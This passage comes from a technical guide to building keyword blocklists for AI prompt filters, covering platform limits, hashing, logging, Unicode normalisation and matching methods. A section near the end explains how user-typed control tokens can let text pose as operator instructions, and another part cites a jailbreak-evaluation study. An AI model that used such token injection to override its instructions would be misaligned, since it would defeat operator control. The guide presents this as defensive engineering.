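The authorities present the standard as a safety measure, citing in its introduction new cybersecurity risks from generative AI and an urgent need for "safety baselines". Moderators elsewhere would be familiar with many of its categories, including terrorism, pornography, ethnic hatred and discrimination by gender or health.

Critics object to the categories that cover political speech. One of the eight risks that need 200 keywords includes "harming the national image", and another is inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the May 2024 draft, the editors wrote that the draft focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The regulator has openly acknowledged some political filtering. Its report on a 2025 campaign,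 quoted by Pan and Xu, credits companies with blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately.

Keyword matching makes the political categories broader in practice than in the standard's text. The standard refers to *incitement* to subversion or separatism, but a keyword list can't distinguish a call to action from a question. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese before their models could answer. DeepSeek also refused when Pan and Xu asked for advice on visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby slope carries an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

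## Storing the list, protecting it and setting the response to a match

A provider that has 10,000 keywords and updates them weekly can't rely on anyone remembering why each word is on the list, so it has to record the reasons. Even Tarnwell, with only five entries, has to store an owner and a review date for each one, because these differ between entries.

### A complete record for one entry

This is Tarnwell's record for "Juniper" after a trial in which most of the matches turned out to concern the router.

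| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ID | 17 |
| String | Juniper |
| Match rule | Whole word, in any mix of capitals and small letters, if "coffee" or "launch" is in the same prompt |
| Language | All |
| Category | Confidential names |
| Response | Block |
| Scope | Text that staff type or attach, when it goes to a model outside Tarnwell's network |
| Owner | Product manager for coffee machines |
| Reason | Competitors would learn about the machine before the launch |
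| Version | 2 (version 1 also blocked questions about Juniper routers) |
| Expiry date | 14 April 2027, the day of the launch |

It is safer for the expiry date to trigger a reminder to the owner, and for the entry to stay until the owner replies, than for the filter to drop the entry automatically. If the filter dropped it on 14 April and the launch had slipped to June, the name would go unprotected for weeks and probably nobody would notice.

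The full record is also more sensitive than the word. "Juniper" alone could mean a shrub, but the record identifies it as a coffee machine and gives the date it goes on sale. The filter needs only the ID, string, match rule, language, scope and response, so Tarnwell can keep the rest in a separate file that few people can open.

It will need such a file anyway, because commercial platforms store few of these fields. Microsoft's *Quickstart* for Azure AI Content Safety, a text-checking service, shows items with an ID, a description, the text and a flag for regular expressions. According to AWS's *GuardrailWord*, an Amazon Bedrock entry has the text, an action and an on-off switch for prompts, and another pair for answers. Neither service's entries have a field for an owner or an expiry date. One of Alibaba Cloud's moderation services stores a language and a match mode, but only for a whole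 library of keywords at once.

### Three platforms compared

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, accepts both exact terms and regular expressions. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that accepts only exact words and short phrases for Bedrock, the company's service for running language models. Alibaba Cloud lets customers combine keywords, according to *Library management*.

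| | Azure blocklists | Bedrock word filters | Alibaba Cloud keyword libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | A term or regular expression of up to 1,000 characters | A word or phrase of up to three words and 100 characters | A keyword of up to 50 characters, with AND and NOT |
| Number of items | 10,000 per list | 10,000 per word list | 100,000 per account, in up to 20 libraries |
| Where the customer attaches it | A filter configuration, for prompts or answers | A guardrail, with separate settings for prompts and answers | A service's rules, as a blocklist or an allowlist |
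| Result of a match | A block, or a report of the match | A block, or a report of the match | A label that the application can act on |

Bedrock also limits the size of a list. AWS's *Prerequisites for using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* allows up to 10,000 items and 50 KB in total, so 10,000 items could average only about five bytes each, or four letters and a line break. "Juniper" takes eight bytes with its line break, and words of that length would fill the list at about 6,250 items. Chinese characters usually take three bytes each, so a list of two-character words would fill up at about 7,100 items, well short of the 10,000 that China's standard recommends.

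The 50 KB cap may apply only to the file a customer uploads. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists limits on the number of words and the length of each, but not this cap. A customer with a long list should try loading it before choosing the platform.

Alibaba Cloud's page lists a limit of 1,000 lines per library, which probably applies only to keywords typed in by hand. With one keyword per line, 20 libraries of that size would hold only 20,000 keywords, a fifth of what the account allows. Alibaba Cloud also tells customers to import a file to add more than 1,000 keywords at once.

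Tarnwell's five entries are far below all these limits, but not every platform can store them all in one list. An Azure blocklist can hold the access-key pattern because it accepts regular expressions. On Bedrock, the pattern has to go in the separate filter for sensitive information, which takes up to 30 regular expressions in most regions. Alibaba Cloud has the simplest way to require a second word: a customer joins two keywords with "&" and excludes another with "~". For example, "Juniper&coffee~router" should match a prompt about the coffee machine but not one that mentions a router.

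A list created on Azure has no effect until the customer attaches it to a filter configuration and applies that configuration to a model. Microsoft supports blocklists only for Azure OpenAI models. The sample command in Microsoft's instructions attaches the list only to the model's answers, so a customer who wants to check prompts has to change "completionBlocklists" to "promptBlocklists".

### Choosing a response

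| Response | What it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Access keys and unreleased names | A false alarm stops someone's work |
| Mask | Card numbers and other details that the model can do without | The answer may be worse |
| Warn | Words with an innocent use, typed by people who know which use they meant | People start clicking past frequent warnings |
| Send to review | Rare, serious cases that can wait | Someone has to read the prompt |
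| Log only | New entries on trial, and mild swearing | The text goes through |

**Masking** can remove something the model needs. If a customer disputes which of two cards Tarnwell charged, the model can't tell the cards apart once masking has replaced both numbers with the same tag. The application should show the employee what it masked so that a strange answer isn't a surprise.

**Warnings** would have suited "Juniper" in its first weeks. A technician who sees "This prompt mentions Juniper. Send it anyway?" knows that he means the router. A warning won't stop someone who intends to leak the name. None of the three platforms has a warning setting for its word lists, so the application has to show the warning itself when a match is reported. Bedrock reports a match after the prompt has gone ahead, so to warn people in time, Tarnwell has to run the check on its own network or on the employee's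 computer.

**Review** comes from the moderation of posts and pictures, which can wait an hour for a decision. Alibaba Cloud's *Custom text library* offers lists of text to send for human review, and Tencent Cloud's *Custom Keyword Library* lets customers set a library for image and audio moderation to either "Block" or "Review". Someone chatting with an assistant expects an answer in seconds, so holding a prompt for review makes sense only for slow jobs, such as translating 400 product manuals overnight. For ordinary prompts, a platform can log the matches and assign someone to read them afterwards.

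**Logging alone** isn't always available. Microsoft's guardrails can report a problem without blocking it when they protect a model, but they always block when they protect an agent. To try out a change on an agent, Tarnwell would need a test copy that nobody relies on.

### What the error message should reveal

When an Azure blocklist stops a prompt, the application receives error 400 with a short message and structured details. The message refers to Azure OpenAI's "content management policy" and includes a request to modify the prompt and retry. The details include the code "content_filter" and, under custom blocklists, an item marked as filtered with an ID such as "pizza". This ID is probably the name of the list rather than the matching word, because Microsoft's example of a blocked answer has "myBlocklistName" in the same place.

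If so, the error doesn't identify the word that matched, and an employee who pasted in a 30-page contract has little idea what to change. The application does receive the list's name, though, so Tarnwell shouldn't call a list "juniper-launch".

Advising people to modify the prompt and retry works well when the match is a swear word, but it is bad advice when the match is a secret. An employee who deletes the code name "Juniper" but leaves "the coffee machine we launch in spring" will get an answer and will have given away the same information.

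Microsoft's separate checking service returns more detail to the application. The sample result in its *Quickstart* includes the list's name, the item's ID and the matching text, "bleed". The application's developer can decide how much of this to show the user.

Repeating the matched word to staff does little harm because they have just typed it, but giving the reason can do a lot of harm. If someone in accounts asks for a recipe for coffee with juniper syrup, a message that Juniper is an unreleased product would reveal the secret. A better message would be: "We didn't send this prompt because it contains 'Juniper'. If you need to use the word, contact the security desk and quote 4417." The security desk can use the number to find the log record. On Bedrock, the application would have to assemble this message, because AWS provides one message for all the prompts that a guardrail blocks.

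A public chatbot should reveal less in its refusal messages, since strangers could use the details to work out what is on the list. Vague messages slow them down but don't stop them, because every refusal still reveals something about the list, so repeated blocks are worth monitoring. Elastic's *Unusual High Word Policy Blocks Detected*, a rule for the company's log-analysis software, runs every ten minutes and raises an alert when there are many word-filter blocks, a possible sign of misuse or probing. It will sometimes flag a frustrated customer who kept retrying because the message didn't say which word was blocked.

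When Azure blocks an answer, it returns code 200, the ordinary code for success, because it cuts the answer off only when a match appears. It marks the block with the finish reason "content_filter". An application that checks only for error codes may show the user part of an answer with no explanation.

### On a server or in the user's software

A company can keep its list on a server or ship it inside software that people install, such as a browser extension or a code editor plug-in. Storing the list on a server keeps the file away from users and lets one edit apply to everyone, but the prompt must reach the server before it can be checked. Installed software can block a secret before it leaves the computer, even without a connection. However, every user then has a copy of the list to inspect and perhaps alter, and old copies stay in use until each computer updates.

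Tarnwell can get most of both advantages by running the filter on a server inside its own network. Staff can't open the list, and a blocked prompt never leaves the company. The server won't screen prompts that an employee enters into a chatbot on a personal phone, but neither would a plug-in on their work laptop.

### The Copilot list

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, came with a list of forbidden words stored as hashes, a coded form meant to be hard to reverse. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found 1,170 words in it.

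According to NYU's *Banned*, the list stopped Copilot from responding to input that contained offensive terms and from producing them. It also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", words that turn up in ordinary programming. A developer writing a country menu for a delivery form needs "Israel", and one labelling election data may need "liberal".

Dolan-Gavitt called the method "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought that some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. He doubted that regulation was the reason and said that, altruism aside, no company wanted to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI going wrong.

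A company might add "Palestine" because a model can complete a sentence about Palestine offensively without using a slur. A word list can't catch that, so the easy solution is to block the subject. Hashing made this choice harder to question, because a developer whose suggestions stopped at "Israel" couldn't have found out why by opening a list with no readable words. Once a researcher had worked out the entries, the list itself became an embarrassment. A company that ships a list to its users should assume that somebody will read it, and should include only entries it would be willing to defend in public. Writing down a reason for each entry, as Tarnwell does, is a good way to find the ones it couldn't defend.

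### Why hashing protects words poorly

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and a good function makes it impractical to calculate the text from the hash. A filter can therefore store its list as hashes, with no readable words, and compare them with the hash of each word in a prompt.

Someone with a copy of the hashed list can recover words without reversing the hash, by hashing every word in a dictionary with the same function and looking for matches. At a million hashes a second, checking 500,000 words takes half a second. An invented code name is only a little safer. Seven lowercase letters can be arranged in 26⁷, or about 8 billion, ways, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in eight seconds.

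Long random strings are much harder to guess. An access key with 16 random capitals or digits has 36¹⁶ possibilities, about 8 × 10²⁴, and the same card would need around 250 million years to try them all. If Tarnwell wanted to block one particular key without storing it in readable form, a hash would work well.

Websites protect passwords, which can also be easy to guess, with hash functions that are slow on purpose. That works because a login requires only one hash, but a prompt filter has to hash every word. If each hash took a tenth of a second, a 500-word prompt would take 50 seconds.

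Mixing a secret key into the hash is a better defence, because nobody can test guesses without the key. This works on a server, but software on a user's computer would also need the key, and anyone who can extract the list from the software can probably extract the key too.

Hashing also restricts what the list can contain. A hash of "Juniper" won't match "Junipers", because adding one letter changes the whole hash. The access-key entry can't be hashed, because it is a pattern that matches a vast number of strings. In practice, hashing a word list mainly keeps people who happen to open the file from seeing slurs.

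Encryption is reversible for anyone with the key, so it can protect patterns as well as words. On a server, it protects the list if someone steals a disk or a backup. AWS encrypts guardrails by default and lets customers use their own key. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a similar option, in which the customer can revoke the key and audit its use. Encryption doesn't hide the list from an employee whose account can open it. An encrypted list in the user's software also has the same problem with keys as a hashed one.

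### Who can read and change the list

A list of confidential names is itself confidential, because a leaked copy would reveal every product on it, not just the one named in a careless prompt. Tarnwell should therefore keep unreleased names in a separate list that only a few people can read, though it could let the whole company see its list of swear words.

The right to edit the list should be limited too. In Microsoft's system, configuring guardrails requires the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher, which gives a product manager more power than they need to add one word. The product manager could instead propose the entry and have an administrator load it, so a second person would also review it. A reviewer from IT might have prevented the trouble with "Juniper".

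Platforms should be as careful about who can edit an allowlist as about who can delete blocklist entries. Alibaba Cloud's service skips allowlisted keywords during analysis, so a careless addition can leave a gap in screening even though the blocklist hasn't changed.

A list also has no effect in an application that doesn't use it. In Microsoft's system, a guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on the underlying model, and an application can also specify a guardrail for a single request. Tarnwell should regularly check which guardrail each application and agent actually uses.

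### Releasing and reversing a change

A bad entry can block thousands of prompts before anybody complains, so Tarnwell should release changes in stages. After a new entry passes its logging trial, it could block prompts for one team of 20 people before it does so for the whole company. Microsoft recommends testing on a model that isn't in production and repeating measurements after every change.

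Microsoft also advises customers to start with restrictive settings and relax them later. Whether to do that or begin with a trial that only logs depends on the entry. Tarnwell can block matches to the access-key pattern from the first day, because false alarms are rare and misses are serious, but an ordinary word like "Juniper" needs the trial first.

Reversing a change also takes time. A new term on an Azure blocklist can take about five minutes to work, and changes to Tencent Cloud's libraries can take up to ten. A public service with a million prompts a day receives about 3,500 in five minutes. Microsoft says that assigning a different guardrail to a model on Azure takes effect immediately, so the quickest way to undo a bad edit may be to keep the old list attached to a second guardrail and switch the model to that guardrail, rather than edit the faulty list.

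AWS allows up to 20 versions of a guardrail. A customer who saves a new version every week would reach that limit in less than five months, so Tarnwell should also keep its own history of the list. Each version should include a record of who changed what and why, because whoever has to undo a change at night may not be the person who made it.

Changes elsewhere can also switch off a filter. Apache APISIX's *ai-aliyun-content-moderation*, the manual for a gateway add-on that sends prompts to Alibaba's moderation service, warns that if the access secret is wrong, the check fails and the prompt may still go to the model. The only sign is a line in the gateway's error log. Tarnwell could detect this by adding an invented word, such as "quervoplist", to the list and having a program send it every few minutes. If the word gets through, the filter isn't working.

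### Secrets in the logs

A secret that a filter keeps from the model may still end up in a log. AWS warns that blocked content appears as plain text in Bedrock's model invocation logs if the customer has turned them on. KQL Search's *Foundry*, a ready-made log query for Microsoft's platform, finds every match with a custom blocklist, such as a list of project code names, and returns the full prompt with the agent's name and the conversation ID.

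A log of flagged prompts is a good target for anyone looking for access keys and product names, because it has a much higher concentration of secrets than ordinary traffic. In Tarnwell's sample week, 68% of flagged prompts warranted a flag, compared with 5% of all prompts.

Turning the log off would remove the risk, but Tarnwell could then no longer tell a false alarm from a correct block. A compromise is to record the time, the entry's ID and version, the response, and about ten words around the match, with the match masked. "How do I restart the [entry 17] router" is enough to identify a false alarm, and masking the access key in a settings file keeps a working key out of the log.

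Masking works better for keys than for product names, because the words around a name can reveal what it refers to. For example, "Write a launch announcement for [entry 17], our new coffee machine" still gives away most of the secret. For confidential names, Tarnwell should let only the entry's owner and one reviewer read the surrounding words, and should delete those words once the reviewer has judged the match.

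## Preparing the prompt for comparison

To mask "Juniper" in a prompt or a log, a filter first has to find the word, which it does by comparing numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, assigns a number to each character. Many characters look the same on a screen but have different numbers, so two strings can look identical and still fail to match. The remedy, called normalisation, is to convert the prompt and the list entries to one standard form before comparing them.

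### Why identical text can differ

The "é" in "café" can be one character, or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent that the computer draws on top. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the Unicode standard, defines two kinds of equivalence in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025). The two versions of "é" are canonically equivalent, which means they should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that stand for the same thing but may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

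Some look-alikes aren't equivalent in either sense, such as curly and straight apostrophes, or the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а".

Most of these differences get into prompts by accident. PDFs often store the "ff" in "coffee" as a single character, called a ligature. Phones and word processors replace straight apostrophes with curly ones. Web pages and documents can contain soft hyphens, which are invisible marks showing where a word may break at the end of a line. Anyone who pastes text into a chatbot may paste these characters too.

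### One sentence through every step

Suppose someone in Tarnwell's marketing department copies a line from a draft and asks the assistant, "Please proofread Juniper's coffee brochure." The application sends the prompt as JSON, a common data-exchange format that can represent unusual characters with codes.

| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| As received | `Please proofread Juniper\u2019s co\ufb00ee bro\u00adchure.` |
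| 1. Decode | Please proofread Juniper’s coﬀee bro[soft hyphen]chure. |
| 2. Apply NFKC | Please proofread Juniper’s coffee bro[soft hyphen]chure. |
| 3. Fold case | please proofread juniper’s coffee bro[soft hyphen]chure. |
| 4. Handle invisible and look-alike characters | please proofread juniper's coffee brochure. |
| 5. Split into words | please / proofread / juniper / s / coffee / brochure |

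Tarnwell's entry blocks "Juniper" only if "coffee" or "launch" is in the same prompt. A filter that only decoded and lowercased the prompt would have found "juniper" but missed "coffee" because of the ligature, and would have let the prompt through.

Decoding reverses the encoding that the software applied to send the text. Here it turns three codes back into a curly apostrophe, a ligature and a soft hyphen.

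NFKC is one of Unicode's four normalisation forms. It breaks each character into its parts using both canonical and compatibility equivalence, puts any accents into a fixed order, and then recombines letters and accents where a single character exists for the pair. It doesn't rebuild ligatures. Another form, NFC, uses only canonical equivalence and would have kept the ligature in "coffee". Neither form changes basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks, so many English prompts come out unchanged.

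Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* explains that normalisation preserves capitals, so case folding is a separate step. Tarnwell should use Unicode's standard case folding rather than a lower-case function that follows the computer's language setting. In Turkish, the lower-case form of "I" is a dotless "ı", so a server with Turkish settings could turn "JUNIPER" into "junıper", which wouldn't match the entry.

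The word splitter in this example cuts at apostrophes, so "juniper's" becomes "juniper", which matches the list, and a stray "s". Other splitters keep "juniper's" as one word, so Tarnwell would have to list the possessive too if it used one of them.

Few companies need to write these steps from scratch. ICU, a widely used software library for handling text in the world's languages, includes functions for normalisation, case folding and word splitting. According to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026), the latest version follows Unicode 18, which has 172,808 characters.

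### Invisible and look-alike characters

Deleting all invisible characters from a prompt would damage Persian text, just as banning them would. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, removing a similar character spoils the written form of "Sri Lanka". Tarnwell can delete these characters from the copy it uses for comparison, as long as the model receives the original.

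If a prompt contains a long run of invisible characters, a filter could send it to review as well as deleting the characters from its copy. For example, a warranty question doesn't need 50 variation selectors in a row. These are invisible characters that choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a colour emoji and a plain symbol. When the Unicode Consortium released Unicode 18 in September 2026, it recommended that software make improperly used variation selectors visible because, according to research, attackers can use sequences of them against AI applications.

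The Consortium publishes a table that maps each group of look-alike characters to one representative. Software removes invisible characters, replaces the rest according to the table and normalises the text again to produce what the Consortium calls a skeleton. "Paypal" has the same skeleton whether its second letter is Latin or Cyrillic.

The table also changes ordinary text. It turns the digit 1 into a small letter "l", so the test card number 4012 8888 8888 1881 would no longer be all digits and Tarnwell's card pattern would miss it. The table disagrees with NFKC on 31 characters, according to a blog post by the programmer paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, the long "s" in an eighteenth-century recipe looks like an "f", but NFKC correctly converts it to an "s".

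The Consortium warns that software that flags every word with a possible look-alike in another alphabet will catch many legitimate words, because many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other. Tarnwell can avoid most of these false alarms by checking only whether a word has the same skeleton as one of its confidential names. For everything else, it probably needs only a short table of its own that converts curly apostrophes and quotation marks to straight ones, which was all the example sentence needed.

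### A list that knew only straight apostrophes

An apostrophe can change the result of an experiment. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven language models to see whether the models would give harmful answers. A simple program classified the answers using a fixed list of phrases, and this list failed. The program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase or was shorter than 50 characters, and counted every other answer as a successful attack. The study also tested a separate keyword filter on prompts.

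The listed phrases had only straight apostrophes, but two of the models often wrote curly ones, so a refusal such as "I can’t help with that request, but I can suggest some safer alternatives" could count as a success. At least 80 of the 472 recorded successes (17%) were such refusals, 49 from Llama-3.1-8B and 31 from Llama-3.2-3B.

This error greatly exaggerated the difference between two of Meta's models. The program gave Llama-3.1-8B an attack success rate of 40.8%, compared with 16.8% for the older Llama-3-8B. Without the 49 misread refusals, the newer model's rate drops to 21.2%. When Niloy and Rahaman had another language model judge the answers, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%, though they haven't yet checked that judge against human ratings.

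NFKC wouldn't have prevented the error, because it leaves curly apostrophes as they are. Microsoft cautions that normalisation can't eliminate alternative representations entirely. The list needed both kinds of apostrophe, or a rule to convert one to the other.

### Preparing the entries

List entries have to go through the same steps as the prompt. If Tarnwell converts every prompt to lower case but leaves "Juniper" capitalized on the list, the entry will never match. If the splitter cuts the model number TW-480 into "tw" and "480" in prompts, the filter has to match those two pieces in a row.

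Somebody should reread the entries after this conversion, because it can remove too much. For example, if a rival sold a kettle called the K+, splitting would drop the plus sign, and the remaining entry, "k", would match any standalone "k".

Regular expressions need separate treatment because folding their case can reverse their meaning. In most pattern languages, "\d" means a digit and "\D" means anything except a digit. Tarnwell's access-key pattern looks for "AKIA" followed by capitals or digits, so it can't match a lower-case copy of the prompt. The filter should compare this pattern with the text from before step 3.

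Tarnwell can convert the entries once and save the results. It has to recalculate saved skeletons after a Unicode update, because they can change between versions. Normalised text is safer to store, because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that it will stay the same as long as all its characters existed in the earlier version.

### Converting before checking

A filter that compares a prompt with the list before converting it has a flaw that security engineers have known about for at least twenty years. *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, illustrates it with a program that should open only files in one folder. The program checks that the file path starts with "/safe_dir/" and then works out where the path leads. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes the check but leads out of the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level". Working out the destination before checking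 it fixes the fault.

The same thing would happen if Tarnwell's filter searched the JSON for "coffee". The JSON would contain only "co\ufb00ee", so the filter would pass the prompt. The application would then decode the text and send the model a readable question about Juniper's coffee brochure.

MITRE also advises against decoding the same input twice. Suppose a web developer at Tarnwell asks what "%20" means in a web address. Her browser may send this as "%2520", because "%25" is the code for a percent sign. Decoding once restores the "%20" she typed. Decoding again turns it into a space, so her question no longer makes sense. If the second decoding happens after the filter runs, it can also produce text that was never checked.

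A tokenizer can also change a prompt after the filter has checked it. Some programming languages store an emoji as two units, so cutting a long prompt at a length limit can leave half an emoji at the end. The copy of tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, on Gemfury replaces such invalid halves during encoding. According to a comment in the code, decoding the tokens may then not return the original string. This is harmless in most prompts, but it's tidier to repair the text before the filter compares it.

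Joining texts can also undo normalisation. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a separate accent, each may be normalised while the combined text isn't. An application that adds a document to a question should normalise the text around the join again.

### Keeping the original and its positions

The converted text is for comparison only, because each conversion step removes information. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

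| Original | After conversion | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1¼ litres | 11/4 litres | A recipe now calls for 2¾ litres |
| 10² | 102 | A calculation gives the wrong answer |
| Two variables in a program, "Total" and "total" | total, total | The program may stop working |
| The surname Weiß | weiss | It becomes the same as another surname, Weiss |
| Persian for "a letter" | Persian for "names of" | The sentence changes its meaning |

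The model should receive the text as the user wrote it, apart from anything the filter masks. The filter must therefore mask the original text, where character positions often differ from those in the copy prepared for comparison.

In the example sentence, "coffee" begins at character 28 in both versions. It ends at character 32 in the original, where the ligature counts as one character, and at character 33 in the converted text. The text after it is shifted by one character up to the soft hyphen, which the filter removes. If a card number came straight after "coffee" and the filter used the converted positions to mask it in the original, the mask would start one character late, leaving the first digit visible and covering the character after the number.

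To avoid this, the filter can store the original position of every converted character. Both letters of the converted "ff" then map to character 30, the ligature. When a match covers only one of those letters, the filter should mask the whole ligature, because a single character can't be partly masked.

One function in the copy of the tiktoken tokenizer at Gemfury returns the position where each model token starts. For "hello world", which has two tokens, it returns 0 and 5. An engineer can use these positions to find the model tokens that correspond to a match.

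Conversion can also change a prompt's length. For example, NFKC replaces one compact Japanese character with the full word for "apartment", which has four characters. A platform with a strict length limit may need to check the length of the converted text too.

### Languages without spaces

Step 5 is fairly easy in English because spaces separate most words. Microsoft's *Text boundaries* explains that Thai, Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, and that Vietnamese puts them between syllables. The Vietnamese word for "coffee", "cà phê", contains a space, so a filter has to treat it as a phrase. For Thai, Lao, Chinese and Japanese, the Unicode Consortium (2026) recommends looking words up in a dictionary or using a comparable method.

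Ignoring word boundaries is simpler, but it causes the same kind of false alarm as AOL's filter did in Scunthorpe. The Chinese sentence 研究生命的起源 means "study the origin of life". Its first two words are 研究 ("study") and 生命 ("life"), but its first three characters, 研究生, spell "graduate student". A filter that searched for 研究生 anywhere in a prompt would flag this sentence about biology.

Splitting the text into words creates a risk of misses instead. Suppose Tarnwell adds the Chinese word for juniper, 杜松, to its list and requires 咖啡 ("coffee") in the same prompt for a match. Many splitters would keep 咖啡机 ("coffee machine") as one word, so a whole-word search for 咖啡 would miss it, and Tarnwell would have to list both. An invented product name is even harder to match because it isn't in the splitter's dictionary, so the splitter may cut it into single characters. Adding confidential names to that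 dictionary helps, but the dictionary file then needs the same protection as the list.

Updating the splitter can also move word boundaries. In August 2026, the Unicode Consortium released a preview of redesigned splitters in ICU4X, a smaller relative of ICU, and asked users to report on their accuracy. A company that changes its splitter should run its old test prompts through the filter again, even if the list hasn't changed.

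### Control tokens in the user's text

An application puts control tokens around each message so that the model can tell the company's instructions from the user's text. If a user types the characters of a control token and the tokenizer converts them into the real one, the model receives the same number as it would if the application had inserted the token. It may then treat the rest of the user's text as a new message from the company.

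The application therefore has to reject the marker or encode it as ordinary text. By default, tiktoken rejects it with an error. In the copy at Gemfury, an empty "disallowed_special" setting turns the marker into ordinary tokens, and listing it in "allowed_special" turns it into a control token.

A developer can make this choice separately for each marker. The "allowed_special" setting is suitable only for text that comes from the application itself. It is a mistake to join Tarnwell's instructions, the markers and the user's question into one string and then allow control tokens throughout. It is safer to encode the user's text separately as ordinary text and add the control tokens afterwards. Code from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, makes this easier by providing separate functions for ordinary text and control tokens.

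Encoding the marker as ordinary text is usually better for users than rejecting it. An engineer at Tarnwell who is learning how language models work can then ask what the marker does and get an answer, though the prompt uses a few extra model tokens. Rejection makes more sense for a public warranty chatbot, whose customers have little reason to type a control token. If another company runs the model, that company controls the tokenizer, and Tarnwell has to rely on its own list entry or ask the provider which setting it uses.

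### Files, web pages and tool results

Text from files, web pages and tools needs the same preparation as typed text, and often more decoding. An old text file may use a Windows encoding in which the curly apostrophe is a single byte that isn't valid by itself in UTF-8. On a web page, a decorative first letter may have its own formatting code, so the program has to remove the code and join "J" to "uniper" before comparing the text. A tool may return JSON inside other JSON, in which case the program has to decode each layer once. This doesn't break MITRE's rule, because the software encoded the text twice.

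Applications often cut long documents into pieces so that a search can find the relevant part. A cut could separate "Juniper" from "coffee", and then neither piece would match the entry, so Tarnwell should check the whole document first.

The program that splits the documents may also check for control tokens. LangChain's *from tiktoken encoder* describes a text splitter that has the same two settings as tiktoken and disallows every control token by default. Loading a handbook on language models could therefore cause an error. However, the splitter uses the vocabulary of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, unless the developer chooses another. That vocabulary doesn't include the start-of-message marker of gpt-oss, so a document containing this marker would pass without an error. The developer should select the vocabulary of the model that will read the document, and encode the document as ordinary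 text when passing it to that model.

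## Matching the prompt against the list

Once the prompt and the entries are in the same form, the filter can search the prompt for each entry. The developer's definition of a match determines which prompts the filter flags. The search method mostly determines how long the check takes, although one bad pattern can stop a whole service.

### Four kinds of match

Suppose Tarnwell gives a secret new toaster the code name "Rye" and adds it to the list next to "Juniper". A filter could look for the two names in any of these ways:

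- Whole-word matching finds an entry only where it stands alone as a word.
- Substring matching finds the entry's letters anywhere, even inside a longer word.
- Regular-expression matching uses patterns, here `\bjunipers?\b` and `\brye toasters?\b`, where "\b" means the edge of a word and "?" makes the letter before it optional.
- Approximate matching finds words that differ slightly from an entry, here by at most one letter.

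In this comparison, "Juniper" counts as a match even if the prompt doesn't contain "coffee" or "launch". The first four prompts should be flagged, and the last three are harmless.

| Prompt | Whole word | Substring | Regular expression | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a slogan for the Rye toaster | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Is Rye ready to sell? | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
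| When do Junipers go on sale? | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Is the Junper brochure done? | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| How do I clean an air fryer? | Passed | False alarm | Passed | Passed |
| Suggest a recipe for rye bread | False alarm | False alarm | Passed | False alarm |
| Will the dye stain my kettle? | Passed | Passed | Passed | False alarm |

Substring matching would work badly for a company that sells air fryers, because it would flag every "fryer" for containing "rye". Approximate matching catches all four leaks but also flags "dye". The regular expressions cause no false alarms, but only because the one for the toaster requires the word "toaster", so it misses prompts that leave that word out. As with "Juniper", a rarer name would have avoided most of these problems.

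Vendors match keywords in different ways. ByteChef matches whole words, so "cat" matches "cat!" but not "cats" or "category". *Keyword Blocklist*, from the manual for PromptGate, a product that filters requests to models, describes substring matching, so "foo" matches "foobar". PromptGate directs customers who want whole-word matching to a different filter, where they can write a regular expression. If Tarnwell moved its list unchanged from ByteChef to PromptGate, substring matching would cause it to block questions about air fryers.

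Even a vendor can mix up the two settings. Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner*, the manual page for an open-source check, has a sample list of financial companies that a business might not want mentioned. The sample code selects substring matching, but the explanation under it describes whole-word matching. With this code, "Citi" would block questions about cities. In Protect AI's *Ban Substrings*, the page for the version that checks answers, the code and the explanation both use whole-word matching.

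The sample list is also missing a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance". The sample is in Python, which silently joins the two into a single entry, "ChaseM1 Finance", that will probably never match anything. With the comma in place, substring matching would cause a worse problem, because "Chase" would block every prompt containing "purchase". A test with one prompt for each company, plus a few ordinary questions, would have revealed both mistakes.

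Regular expressions give the developer more control, but small details in a pattern change what it matches. According to the manual for NVIDIA's guardrail software, `\bpassword\b` matches "password" but not "passwords". Red Hat's sample configuration uses a similar pattern for "password", "secret", "API key" and "token". This pattern flags a harmless question such as "What is a token?" but misses "DB_PASSWORD", a common way to label a password in a settings file, because most pattern languages count an underscore as part of a word.

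Red Hat's pattern for American Social Security numbers matches three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens. Because it doesn't require a word boundary at either end, it also matches the middle of a longer reference number such as 5123-45-67890.

### Looking up words by their hash

For whole-word matching, a hash table is much faster than the obvious method of searching the whole prompt for each entry in turn. Copilot's list also uses hashing, but to keep its entries secret.

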